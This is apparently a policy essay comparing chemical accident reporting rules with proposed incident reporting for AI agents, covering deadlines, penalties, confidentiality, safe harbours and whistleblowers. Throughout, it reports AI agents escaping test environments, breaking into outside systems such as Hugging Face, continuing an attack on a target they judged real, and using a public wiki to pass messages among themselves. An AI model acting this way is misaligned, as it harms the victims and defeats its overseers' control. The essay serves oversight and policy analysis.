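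The Forum's argument about volume is a strong objection to requiring a report of every blocked attempt, but a much weaker one to requiring reports of the few events that only luck stopped and a regular count of the rest. Reporting of hazards that no agent has exploited could stay voluntary, so that engineers can discuss a suspected weakness before they know whether it matters. GovAI would combine its mandate with trial safe harbours, which would address part of the Forum's concern about penalties.

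Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that researchers could check. An auditor could take a random sample of the near misses in developers' records that only luck kept from becoming incidents, and check how many the companies had shared through the Forum within a month. A mandate would add little if they had shared most of them, but if they had shared one in ten, the voluntary channel would be failing at the job the Forum wants it to do. The claim that mandates discourage sharing is harder to test, because the same few companies operate under several countries' laws, but the Forum could at least publish how much its members share before and after a new law takes effect.

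Researchers could also repeat the Dutch diary study with the engineers who respond to alerts at AI companies. For three weeks, the engineers would confidentially write down each unexpected agent action they dealt with, whether they would have reported it, and why. If their reasons for not reporting mostly involved lawyers or penalties, legal protection would matter more than a mandate. If they mostly wrote that nothing had come of the event, a clear duty to report certain events would do more good, because busy engineers would no longer decide whether an event was interesting enough to report.

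## Who must report, how fast, and how silence is discovered

Chemical law places the duty to report on the plant's operator, which controls the site and usually has the equipment, records and witnesses in one place. With an AI agent, several companies may each hold part of the evidence, and none of them may know enough to realise there is anything to report.

### The chain of duty

Under the Seveso Directive, the operator must report an accident to the national authority, and the national government must report it to the European Commission if it meets the Annex VI criteria. The authority must also gather the facts for a full analysis, by inspection or investigation if necessary, and inform the people the accident is likely to affect.

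The American chain is shorter, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024) requires the owner or operator to report directly to the CSB. A company that has already reported the release to the National Response Center only has to give the CSB the reference number within 30 minutes. The rule applies to anyone who owns, leases, operates, controls or supervises the site, so several companies may have to report the same accident. They can agree, in advance or on the day, that one of them will file for all, as long as the joint report contains everything the rule requires.

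An AI agent incident can involve four parties with different evidence. The developer has the model and often a record of its reasoning. The deployer has logs of what the agent did in the deployer's systems. An outside tester may have built the test environment and kept its network records. The victim can find out which files and accounts an intruder touched. In Irregular's tests, each developer could see its own model's runs, but Irregular was best placed to see that its customers shared a problem.

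The operator should normally file the report, as in the chemical industry, because it is closest to the event. If a bank's agent breaks into a supplier's system, the bank should send the first notice. The developer should then add what only it can find out, such as whether the same model has done this when used by other customers. The American state laws put the duty on the developer alone, which works for incidents in the developer's own tests but not for incidents like the bank's.

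When a developer and a tester run an agent together, both should be required to report an incident, and one joint report should satisfy the duty for both. If the law named only one of them, each might argue that the other was responsible. A joint report would also prevent one faulty test from appearing in a register as several unrelated incidents. The contract for the test could specify which company files the report.

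A victim shouldn't have a duty to report, because it often can't tell whose agent attacked it, or whether the attacker was an agent. But it needs somewhere to report voluntarily. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear route to report, and for assuming that a single system is behind each incident. In Germany's fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any explicit coordination, so no single operator would have had a malfunction to report.

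The AI Office has since launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These help with general-purpose models, which a separate part of the AI Act covers.

### The deadlines

The deadlines for a first report range from a few hours to a year.

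| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso Directive, first step | Operator to national authority | As soon as practicable | The accident |
| Seveso Directive, second step | National government to European Commission | As soon as practicable, and within a year | The accident |
| CSB rule | Owner or operator to CSB | 8 hours | The release |
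| SB 53 (California) | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer to a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer to the state | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer to AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved |

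The CSB wants a report within eight hours because it may send investigators. The CSB's guide for companies, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022), explains that the team has to secure evidence at the site and talk to witnesses while their memories are fresh. The board sends a team to few accidents. Companies reported 120 in the 2025 financial year, according to NSPE, an American engineers' society, and the CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) records six new deployments. The board still needs early reports of all the accidents so that it can choose well which ones to investigate.

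California's 15-day deadline is 45 times as long as the CSB's eight-hour one. The wait could do a lot of harm to the victim, who can't cancel a stolen password without knowing about the theft, though it may do little harm to the state office. SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident to the state but not to the victim. A better law would add a separate deadline for warning the victim, perhaps 24 hours from when the operator has good reason to think its agent got into the victim's system.

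The EU Code sets specific deadlines for the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". It allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A likely reason for the shorter deadline is that a breach can spread to other systems while the company is still writing its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

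### When the clock starts

The CSB's eight-hour reporting deadline runs from the release, even if nobody sees it. The board's guide relaxes this for remote or unstaffed sites, where an operator that learns of a release after the deadline must report promptly and explain the delay. The guide treats new facts similarly. If a worker inhales gas, goes home and is admitted to hospital that night, the operator must report as soon as it learns of the admission.

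The AI rules start the clock when the developer knows about the incident. Starting it at the event would put many operators in breach before they knew anything. A five-day clock that started with the Hugging Face break-in on 11 July would have run out on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Counted from that alert, OpenAI was quick. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, as Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reports. OpenAI went public on 21 July, two days after the alert. (An informal briefing is not necessarily the formal report that the Act requires.)

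If a reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Such a deadline also doesn't shorten the time before detection, which can be the longest part of the delay. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September and the police heard in early October, so even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened a delay that began in July by only a week or two.

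It is also hard to establish when a large company knows about an event, because on-call staff may know things that their leaders don't, as happened at OpenAI in June. A law could start the reporting clock when any employee, contractor or outside tester has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable event. A company would then gain nothing by keeping the information from its lawyers.

The CSB's treatment of late discoveries would also work well for AI agents. Every report could give the dates of the event and its discovery and explain any gap between them. If a company repeatedly took two months to discover events, the regulator would know to ask about its monitoring.

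### A short notice, then a full report

A single deadline forces a company to choose between reporting quickly and reporting accurately. Chemical rules avoid this by requiring very little at first. The CSB's form requires contact details, the place and approximate time, a brief description, the chemical involved, an estimate of any property damage and whether there was an evacuation. The company gives the amount released and the numbers of dead and injured only if it knows them. The board thinks filling in the form should take less than ten minutes.

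The company can then correct its report for 30 days without penalty, and for another 60 if it explains why it couldn't do so sooner. The board advises companies to report when they are unsure, because they won't be punished for reporting an accident that turns out not to qualify, but failing to report one that does can lead to enforcement. Under the Seveso Directive, the operator similarly sends details as they become available and updates them if an investigation turns up new facts.

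A first notice about an AI agent could cover which agent acted, when, on whose system, and whether it is still running. The company shouldn't have to give the cause at that stage. Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its July break-ins, and a company that has to name a cause on the first day may pick the most innocent explanation and then feel obliged to defend it.

If the first notice is easy to file, the full report may never follow. The CSB's rule doesn't require companies to send information that emerges after the first 30 days, though the board can ask for it or investigate itself. An AI regulator will usually depend more on what the company sends, so the full report needs its own deadline. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 lets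 a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in September that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. That standard is reasonable for a final report, but applying it to the first report would give companies a reason to wait before filing.

### Who would notice a missing report

Companies find it hard to hide a chemical explosion because neighbours hear it, fire crews respond, hospitals treat the injured, and journalists write about it. The CSB's *ARR Supporting Statement A* (2024) acknowledges that the board long considered internet searches and media monitoring good enough for finding accidents, and the board can still use news coverage to spot accidents that companies have not reported.

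When an AI agent breaks into a system, the only clear trace may be in logs that the developer holds but hasn't searched. Developers' monitoring of their own agents still has gaps, so even an honest company's belief that nothing happened is weak evidence.

Outsiders sometimes discover an incident. According to The Next Web, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts there and used it to pass messages to one another. But those posts were on public pages, and the researchers would not have found the same messages on a private server.

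### Under-reporting and penalties

Even with so many witnesses, some chemical companies don't report. By late 2025, the CSB had processed 586 reports in five years, according to Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025). That is about 117 a year, while the board had forecast 200.

Missing reports probably explain part of the 40% shortfall, but nobody knows how much. The forecast may have been too high, and the board's guide exempts some businesses, such as a car wash with a leaking boiler. The total is also a poor measure of punctuality, because the public database can include late reports, according to the CSB's *Incident Report Rule Form* page.

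The CSB's *EPA Reaches First-Ever Accidental Release Rule Settlement with Pacific Gas & Electric* (2025) describes the first penalty under the rule, which came more than five years after the rule took effect. On 8 June 2023, a natural gas release in San Jose, California, seriously injured a company employee. The board told the company that it had to report the release, but the company still didn't, so the board referred the case to the EPA, which enforces the rule. The company filed its report in 2025, more than 18 months late, and agreed to pay $45,273.

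The board is usually more lenient. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's guide, *Accidental Release Reporting Rule Requires Owners, Operators to Disclose Chemical Accidents*, explains that the board typically contacts companies it believes should have reported. Those that then file immediately usually get a grace period, unless they stayed silent on purpose. The board's chairperson, Steve Owens, said that most companies comply willingly. A single settlement can't show whether the threat of a penalty contributes to that compliance.

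European inspectors have a better chance of finding a leak that nobody outside the plant saw. The Seveso Directive requires them to visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has its own inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. During a visit they can compare a plant's maintenance records with its accident reports. But Europe's enforcement totals combine many kinds of breach, so they don't show how many unreported accidents inspectors have found.

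A small fine may be enough when the regulator is likely to discover an unreported incident. With AI agents, the chance of discovery is much lower, and the size of the fine matters less than it might seem. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

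Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to lose €50 million in business if it reveals a break-in, and has a 2% chance of being found out if it stays silent. The fine would have to exceed €2.5 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice. A fine of 3% of turnover would be that large only for a company with turnover above €83 billion. If the chance of discovery were 30%, a fine of €167 million would be enough.

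Regulators would therefore do better to raise the chance of discovery than to raise fines. They could require every large developer to file a regular statement, even when it has nothing to report. In a quarterly statement, a company might report that it searched 40 million agent runs with internet access and found two break-ins, and describe its search methods. A company that hadn't searched would have to admit it or lie, and a regulator can prove a lie more easily than it can prove that someone should have noticed a few lines in a log.

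The statement would have to specify which runs the company searched, since a search can be narrow. Anthropic's search in July, for example, covered only cybersecurity tests. Auditors could then check a random sample of runs, including some the company had not searched.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office can already demand something close to such a statement by sending a company a formal request for information. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine companies for incomplete answers. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first Claude break-ins.

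According to Mätzler, the first requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

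OpenAI and Anthropic had each handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, so they were probably a second round about the break-ins. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

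The sources differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" both companies. That was true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc on 6 December said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

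If they do, the companies can cite the Act's research exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

The RubyGems case suggests how companies read the duty to report. OpenAI now acknowledges that its agents used the site for what it calls harmless tasks and to collect public information, but says it could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed that there was no report, but did not confirm the breach of the rules that the headline implies. The article also notes that the law is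 unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Euractiv adds that OpenAI did not report the German wiki either. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says it did, and is probably right because it names the official, Regnier, who confirmed that a report had arrived. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

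### What the White House has asked for

The White House task force sets the shortest deadline by demanding immediate disclosure, and it also expects developers to remedy any harm quickly. According to Hoefer, Emil Michael is designing a process that will let developers report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, while the voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA creates separate channels for sharing incidents and near misses with those agencies.

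For an AI agent, "immediately" can only mean immediately after somebody notices. Michael's process will therefore need to specify whose knowledge counts, and whether a company that has not checked its logs can claim ignorance. It will also need a penalty, which will probably require a law.

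## Confidentiality and legal protection

A company that has to report an incident will want to know who can read the report and what they can do with it. Suppose a developer's agent steals patient records from a hospital and the developer tells a regulator. The law could offer four kinds of protection:

- The regulator publishes an account of the theft without naming the developer.
- The regulator names the developer but leaves out how the agent got in, so that nobody can copy the method.
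- The regulator publishes everything, but the hospital can't use the account as evidence if it sues.
- The developer may not punish an engineer who talked to the regulator.

The term "confidentiality" often covers several protections, and a law can provide any one of them without the others. European officials keep the names of chemical companies out of published accident reports, while American officials publish the names but limit what courts can do with the findings.

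### The nameless European register

The public version of eMARS omits company names and accident locations. The European Commission argues on the database's website that a blame culture would greatly reduce information sharing. It doesn't want anyone to use the reports to criticise a company or country, or to build a legal case.

Under the European Union's Seveso Directive, a government has to send the Commission the operator's full name and the site's address, along with the date of the accident, the substances involved and the immediate effects. The Commission has to publish only the non-confidential part of the database. Anonymity therefore hides a company's identity from its neighbours, its customers and the press, but not from its regulator.

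The directive also lets a government hold back its analysis and recommendations beyond the usual one-year deadline if they might affect legal proceedings. The basic facts are still due within the year. Officials in other countries may then know that a tank exploded but not why, which is what they need to know to make their own plants safer. Accidents that end in court are probably worse than average, so the delay is likely to affect some of the most instructive cases.

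The Commission gives no figures to show that anonymity makes reports more candid. Anonymity does prevent a family living beside a chemical plant from using eMARS to find out whether that plant has ever had a major accident. The directive also requires governments to publish basic facts about each site, such as its address and its dangerous substances, but not its accident record.

### Named reports in the United States

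The law that created the Chemical Safety Board, reproduced in the board's *Legislative Authority*, requires the board to report the facts and probable cause of an accident to the public in writing. The board's other records are also public unless a company shows that disclosing them would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position. A company can't use this exception to hide data about the chemical release itself.

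Nobody can use the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it investigated. If the family of a worker killed at Texas City sued BP, their lawyers could not show the jury the board's explanation of the explosion. They could still demand the maintenance records the board used and question the same witnesses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* also bars the board's staff from using the investigation report when they testify.

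This protection covers only the board's conclusions, and only in suits for damages. It does not apply to criminal charges or fines, or to what the company wrote in its first accident notice. The published report also helps lawyers work out which documents to request.

Residents gain a lot from this arrangement. Anyone in Texas City can read that BP's refinery had eight earlier serious incidents with the same drum. In a register without names or locations, those could have looked like unrelated events at eight refineries. But under the same arrangement, injured people may have to pay experts to establish again what the board has already found.

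The CSB can more easily publish names because it depends less on goodwill. It can enter a site after a serious accident, demand documents, and order witnesses to testify. The Commission relies on whatever national authorities choose to write, so it has more reason to keep their goodwill.

### Who may see where the hazards are

The United States has been less open about chemical hazards than about accidents. Plants first had to file risk management plans with the EPA by June 1999, and these plans included an estimate of how far a toxic cloud could travel in the worst case. Officials worried that terrorists would use the estimates to choose targets. That August, Congress restricted public access to the estimates by passing the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999).

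Two government studies then found that public access would encourage companies to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would make deliberate attacks more likely. The compromise was to provide at least 50 federal reading rooms (EPA, 2000). Visitors who showed photo identification could read the estimates for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, and could take handwritten notes but not make copies. (The EPA now gives the limit as ten a year.) People could also see the estimates for plants near their home or workplace, and a separate service told them whether an address might lie in a danger zone.

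The rules on less sensitive information have changed with almost every administration since 2017, as the EPA recounts in its February 2026 proposal. A 2017 rule required plants to give hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days. The agency repealed this in 2019 on security grounds, then restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case toxic clouds would stay within that distance. It also put up an online map of the plants.

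The EPA took the map down after about a year. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*, which relays reporting by The Lever, says the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal, citing security. The agency now proposes to restore the tool without the map, limit searches to county or plant name, and end the right to request information from plants directly. Residents could ask their local emergency planning committee for more information, but about a third of these committees were inactive or of unknown status in a 2023 survey.

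Neither side has strong evidence about security. The Justice Department's 2000 study found that gathering scattered public data in one place helps criminals pick targets, but this was a judgement about what attackers could do. In 2024 the EPA cited two studies finding that public information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and added that none of the industries it now covers had suffered one since the 1970s. However, the most sensitive estimates were off the internet for most of that time, so the absence of attacks can't show that publishing them would be safe. *RMP Public Comment May 2026* (2026), by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental data, objects that the EPA has not substantiated the need for new limits.

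Taking down the map kept little secret. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, a coalition of campaign groups now publishes its own map of the plants, which also shows how far they are from schools and hospitals.

### Does anonymity make reports more honest?

The argument for leaving company names out of reports depends on three assumptions: fear of blame makes companies report less, leaving out the name removes that fear, and other companies can learn as much from a report without the name. If any of these is false, the public loses information and gets little in exchange.

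Fear of blame probably suppresses some reports. BP's planners at Texas City listed it as a risk. But none of the Dutch plant workers who kept diaries gave fear as a reason for leaving out their mistakes. Nobody has measured how many reports fear suppresses in either industry.

Removing a company's name from a report protects the company only from readers who don't already know which company filed it. A company that reports to its regulator still has to worry about the regulator. Newspapers cover a big explosion the same day, and a reader who knows the substance and the rough date can often work out which plant it was. Anonymity works best for small leaks and near misses that no journalist heard about.

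Removing the company's name from a report preserves most of the lesson. An engineer who reads that a certain type of valve corrodes in contact with wet chlorine can check the valves at another plant without knowing whose valve failed. Readers can no longer see patterns at a single company, although regulators can still look for them.

Anonymity in chemical accident reporting depends on there being many plants. A report of a chlorine leak from a corroded valve could have come from many of the 11,059 sites under the directive. There are only about six frontier AI developers, so a blind guess would be right about one time in six. If the report included the detail that agents broke out of a hacking test to steal answers from a website that hosts AI models, most people in the field would name OpenAI.

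Publishing only totals doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. If six developers together report 43 break-ins and five of them have already published their own figures, anyone can work out the sixth developer's figure by subtraction. The victim of an AI incident may also already know whose agent was involved and can say so publicly, as Hugging Face could have.

Leaving out the company's name also removes more of the lesson from an AI incident report than from a chemical one. A chemical report can identify the valve without naming the plant's owner, but an AI report that names the model reveals the company behind it. A bank that uses Claude Opus 4.7 needs to know that this model continued an attack after concluding that its target was real.

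Irregular's tests are a partial exception. Models from several developers attacked outside companies in much the same way, so an anonymous report of one break-in would have been hard to trace to a developer. Anonymity might also work for near misses that never leave a company's network, since any developer's agents might try a blocked web address 300 times. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise reports so that nobody suffers for looking hard for problems, which is probably most useful for such near misses.

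### What the AI laws keep secret

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Because California interprets its reporting threshold so narrowly, the first summary may cover very few incidents, and a total of one or two would be about as easy to trace as a full report.

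The EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including source code, that companies hand over. Neither law requires officials to publish individual incident reports. Both are therefore less open than eMARS, which publishes what happened without naming the company.

| Scheme | Company's name | Account of the event | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
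| eMARS | Hidden from the public | Published, often years later | No bar, but analysis may wait for the case to end |
| CSB | Published | Published for accidents it investigates | Board's conclusions barred from damages suits |
| SB 53 | Left out of the yearly summary | Totals only | No bar |
| EU AI Act | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No bar |

Secrecy can also keep reports from officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. Their example is a warning that an Illinois agency can neither act on nor pass on. The AI Act is more flexible, because the Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

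Some technical details are dangerous to publish. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Naming the software before its maker had fixed the flaw would have helped criminals use the same method elsewhere. Reporting that the agents had escaped, and whose systems they had reached, would have helped attackers very little.

A full incident report may reveal much more than one flaw. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Possible contents include the agent's memory, its tools and how freely it could act. The experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A register of such reports would list attack methods that have worked. The Justice Department had a similar worry about keeping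 chemical data in one place.

Software makers can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, whereas a chlorine tank may stand near the same school for 30 years, and a map of it stays dangerous all that time. An AI regulator could therefore publish the event immediately and the method once the fix is out or a deadline passes, so that a slow company can't keep it secret forever. Software security researchers already work this way and commonly give a company 90 days. The most sensitive logs could stay with the operator, where investigators can inspect them, instead of going into a central database.

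Some weaknesses have no quick fix. If a certain kind of instruction makes every current model ignore its limits, a date alone is a poor guide to when details should be released, and the regulator would have to judge the risk case by case. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach. They could do so only because the basic facts were public.

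The CSB's test for trade secrets would work well for AI incidents. A developer could withhold details of its training methods if it showed that publishing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm. It could never withhold the date of an incident, the model involved or the systems the model reached, which would be the equivalent of chemical release data.

### Safe harbour

A safe harbour limits the legal use of what an operator reports in good faith. Without that limit, the law rewards operators for staying silent. A developer that discovers its agent copied a small firm's customer records will probably never have to compensate the firm if it says nothing, because outsiders rarely discover such break-ins. If it reports the break-in and the report becomes the main evidence against it, it may well have to pay in full.

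A paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and co-written by Asher Brass of the research institute IAPS proposes to protect developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would combine this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests independent auditors could help detect. IAPS summarises the paper in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*.

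A rule that only bars the report as evidence would still let the firm sue over the theft, but the firm would have to prove its case without the report. Immunity would prevent the suit altogether. It would do more to encourage reports, but people harmed by an incident they had no part in would be unable to sue.

The main objection is that even a bar on using reports as evidence can protect negligent developers. A developer could leave its test environment connected to the internet, report the resulting break-in promptly, and then keep the admission out of court. The bar is easier to justify for chemical accidents, because injured people have other evidence, such as hospital records and what the fire crew saw. Two of the companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed anything, so they might have no case if a law kept the developer's logs out of court along with its report.

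The protection should therefore cover the report but not the logs behind it. It should apply only if the operator warns the victim, and it shouldn't stop a regulator from ordering changes. These limits would weaken the incentive to report, since a victim who has been warned can hire a lawyer. But without them, the policy would encourage reporting by sacrificing victims' right to compensation.

In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not if the violation involved a crime or an accident, or if the regulator has found the pilot in violation within the past five years. An AI rule could similarly withhold protection for deliberate or reckless conduct, late reports, and repeats of a problem the company already knew about.

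Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the warnings of May and June 2026 without much legal risk. But it would have had no protection in July if, after reporting them, it had restarted the tests without an adequate fix and let the agents out again. The company would argue that it had fixed the weaknesses it found. A court or regulator would have to decide how thorough a fix must be, so a safe harbour can't remove all uncertainty. No AI law has tested whether a safe harbour would increase reporting.

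### Employees who speak

When the evidence is in a developer's logs, an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders about it. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about how safe that is. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

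OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

The three describe the dismissals differently. Korbak reports being told, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was the job. Wang says that OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, that it had granted this access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October,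 the three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two accounts of Korbak's case may describe the same conduct, since a company could regard something an employee told METR as a breach of its information policy. The three also don't describe a single common reason for their dismissals. But colleagues may become more cautious whether or not the dismissals were justified, because an engineer who can't tell which conversations with investigators break the rules may have fewer of them.

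SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A broader California law protects employees in any industry who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to a manager.

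These protections fit the OpenAI dispute poorly. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, even when the company has hired it. Many of the warnings an evaluator needs would also concern problems short of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thinks an agent's logs look odd may have no particular violation or danger in mind.

European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and if an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer must prove that it had other grounds. In some cases the directive also protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time. It is unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco.

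The Clean Air Act forbids employers from punishing workers who help with proceedings or other action under the act. This would plausibly protect American chemical workers who answer a CSB investigator's questions, though they have only 30 days to file a complaint. AI staff lack this protection, but a law could extend it to those who answer questions from an outside investigator appointed by a regulator or the company. The company could still forbid them to hand over model weights or customers' data. If it dismissed one of them, it would have to give written reasons to the employee and the regulator. The regulator could check those reasons against the investigation's records without making either public.

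## Finding root causes

An investigation is easier when engineers can speak safely, but the investigator still has to decide how far back to trace the causes. Investigators of chemical accidents look for the root cause, which is a fault in design, management or incentives such that fixing it would prevent a whole class of incidents. They reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the barriers that should have interrupted it, and ask which decisions left those barriers weak or missing.

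### The furnace explosion at Monaca

In September 2026 the CSB published its report on an explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, which makes ethylene by heating ethane in seven furnaces. The process leaves a solid carbon residue that collects in large pipes called coke traps. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) explains that Shell had not cleaned the traps since the plant opened in 2022. To clean the trap on Furnace 5, workers cut the furnace off from the rest of the process by closing two motorised valves, one behind the other.

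On 4 June 2025, an engineer who had never done the task before was helping to bring Furnace 5 back into service. The engineer opened a valve by mistake, which left two valves open at once. Some flammable gas from four other furnaces flowed backwards into Furnace 5, where pilot flames were burning, and ignited six minutes after the valve command. Fifteen workers had to leave the area, and Shell put the damage at $95 million.

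Shell had 11 controls that it believed would prevent this. All of them were administrative, meaning they relied on people knowing and following the company's rules. The controls were not independent, because one person's misunderstanding could defeat several of them. If they had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all 11 would have failed together only once in 100 billion attempts.

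The firm that licensed the furnace design had supplied a control panel that could automatically prevent backflow, but Shell hadn't set it up for this stage of the restart. The engineer's screen also made a mistake more likely because it showed three nearly identical valves whose labels differed only in the last digit, and it had no confirmation step.

These weaknesses resulted from Shell's decisions. Its own hazard analysis had identified the backflow as potentially fatal, but the company chose to rely on procedures alone to control it. Shell also gave the job to an engineer with limited knowledge of the process. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) therefore recommends that Shell find every hazard in the unit that it controls only through procedures, and install an engineered control or a safer design wherever the hazard could cause death, serious injury or substantial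 damage.

### How far back to go

The board could accurately have blamed "operator error" and stopped there. Shell might then have retrained or dismissed the engineer, but the next person would have faced the same screen and the same missing barrier. Other companies would have learned only that people sometimes open the wrong valve. The finding about the 11 controls is more useful, because any plant can check whether its own safeguards all depend on people following instructions.

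An investigation that stops at "equipment failure" can also miss the root cause. In January 2023 a reboiler, a vessel that heats liquid, exploded at a Honeywell plant. Eleven months earlier, managers had approved replacing its worn-out shell. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report on Toxic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents* explains that Honeywell never funded the replacement, partly because of staff changes and poor internal communication.

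In May 2026, a tank failure killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and the investigation may reach a similar conclusion. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to AP's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). Investigators still have to establish what the company did with that warning.

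Investigators can also go too far back. Shell may have relied on procedures because they were cheaper, and it may have wanted to save money because of competition, but a plant manager can't fix competition. A sensible stopping point is a decision that somebody can change and that could cause other accidents if left alone. Choosing that point takes judgement, and hindsight can distort it, because a decision that looks reckless after an explosion may have looked ordinary the day before. The CSB also can't replay 4 June with a clearer screen to see whether the engineer would have chosen the right valve.

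### What the rules demand

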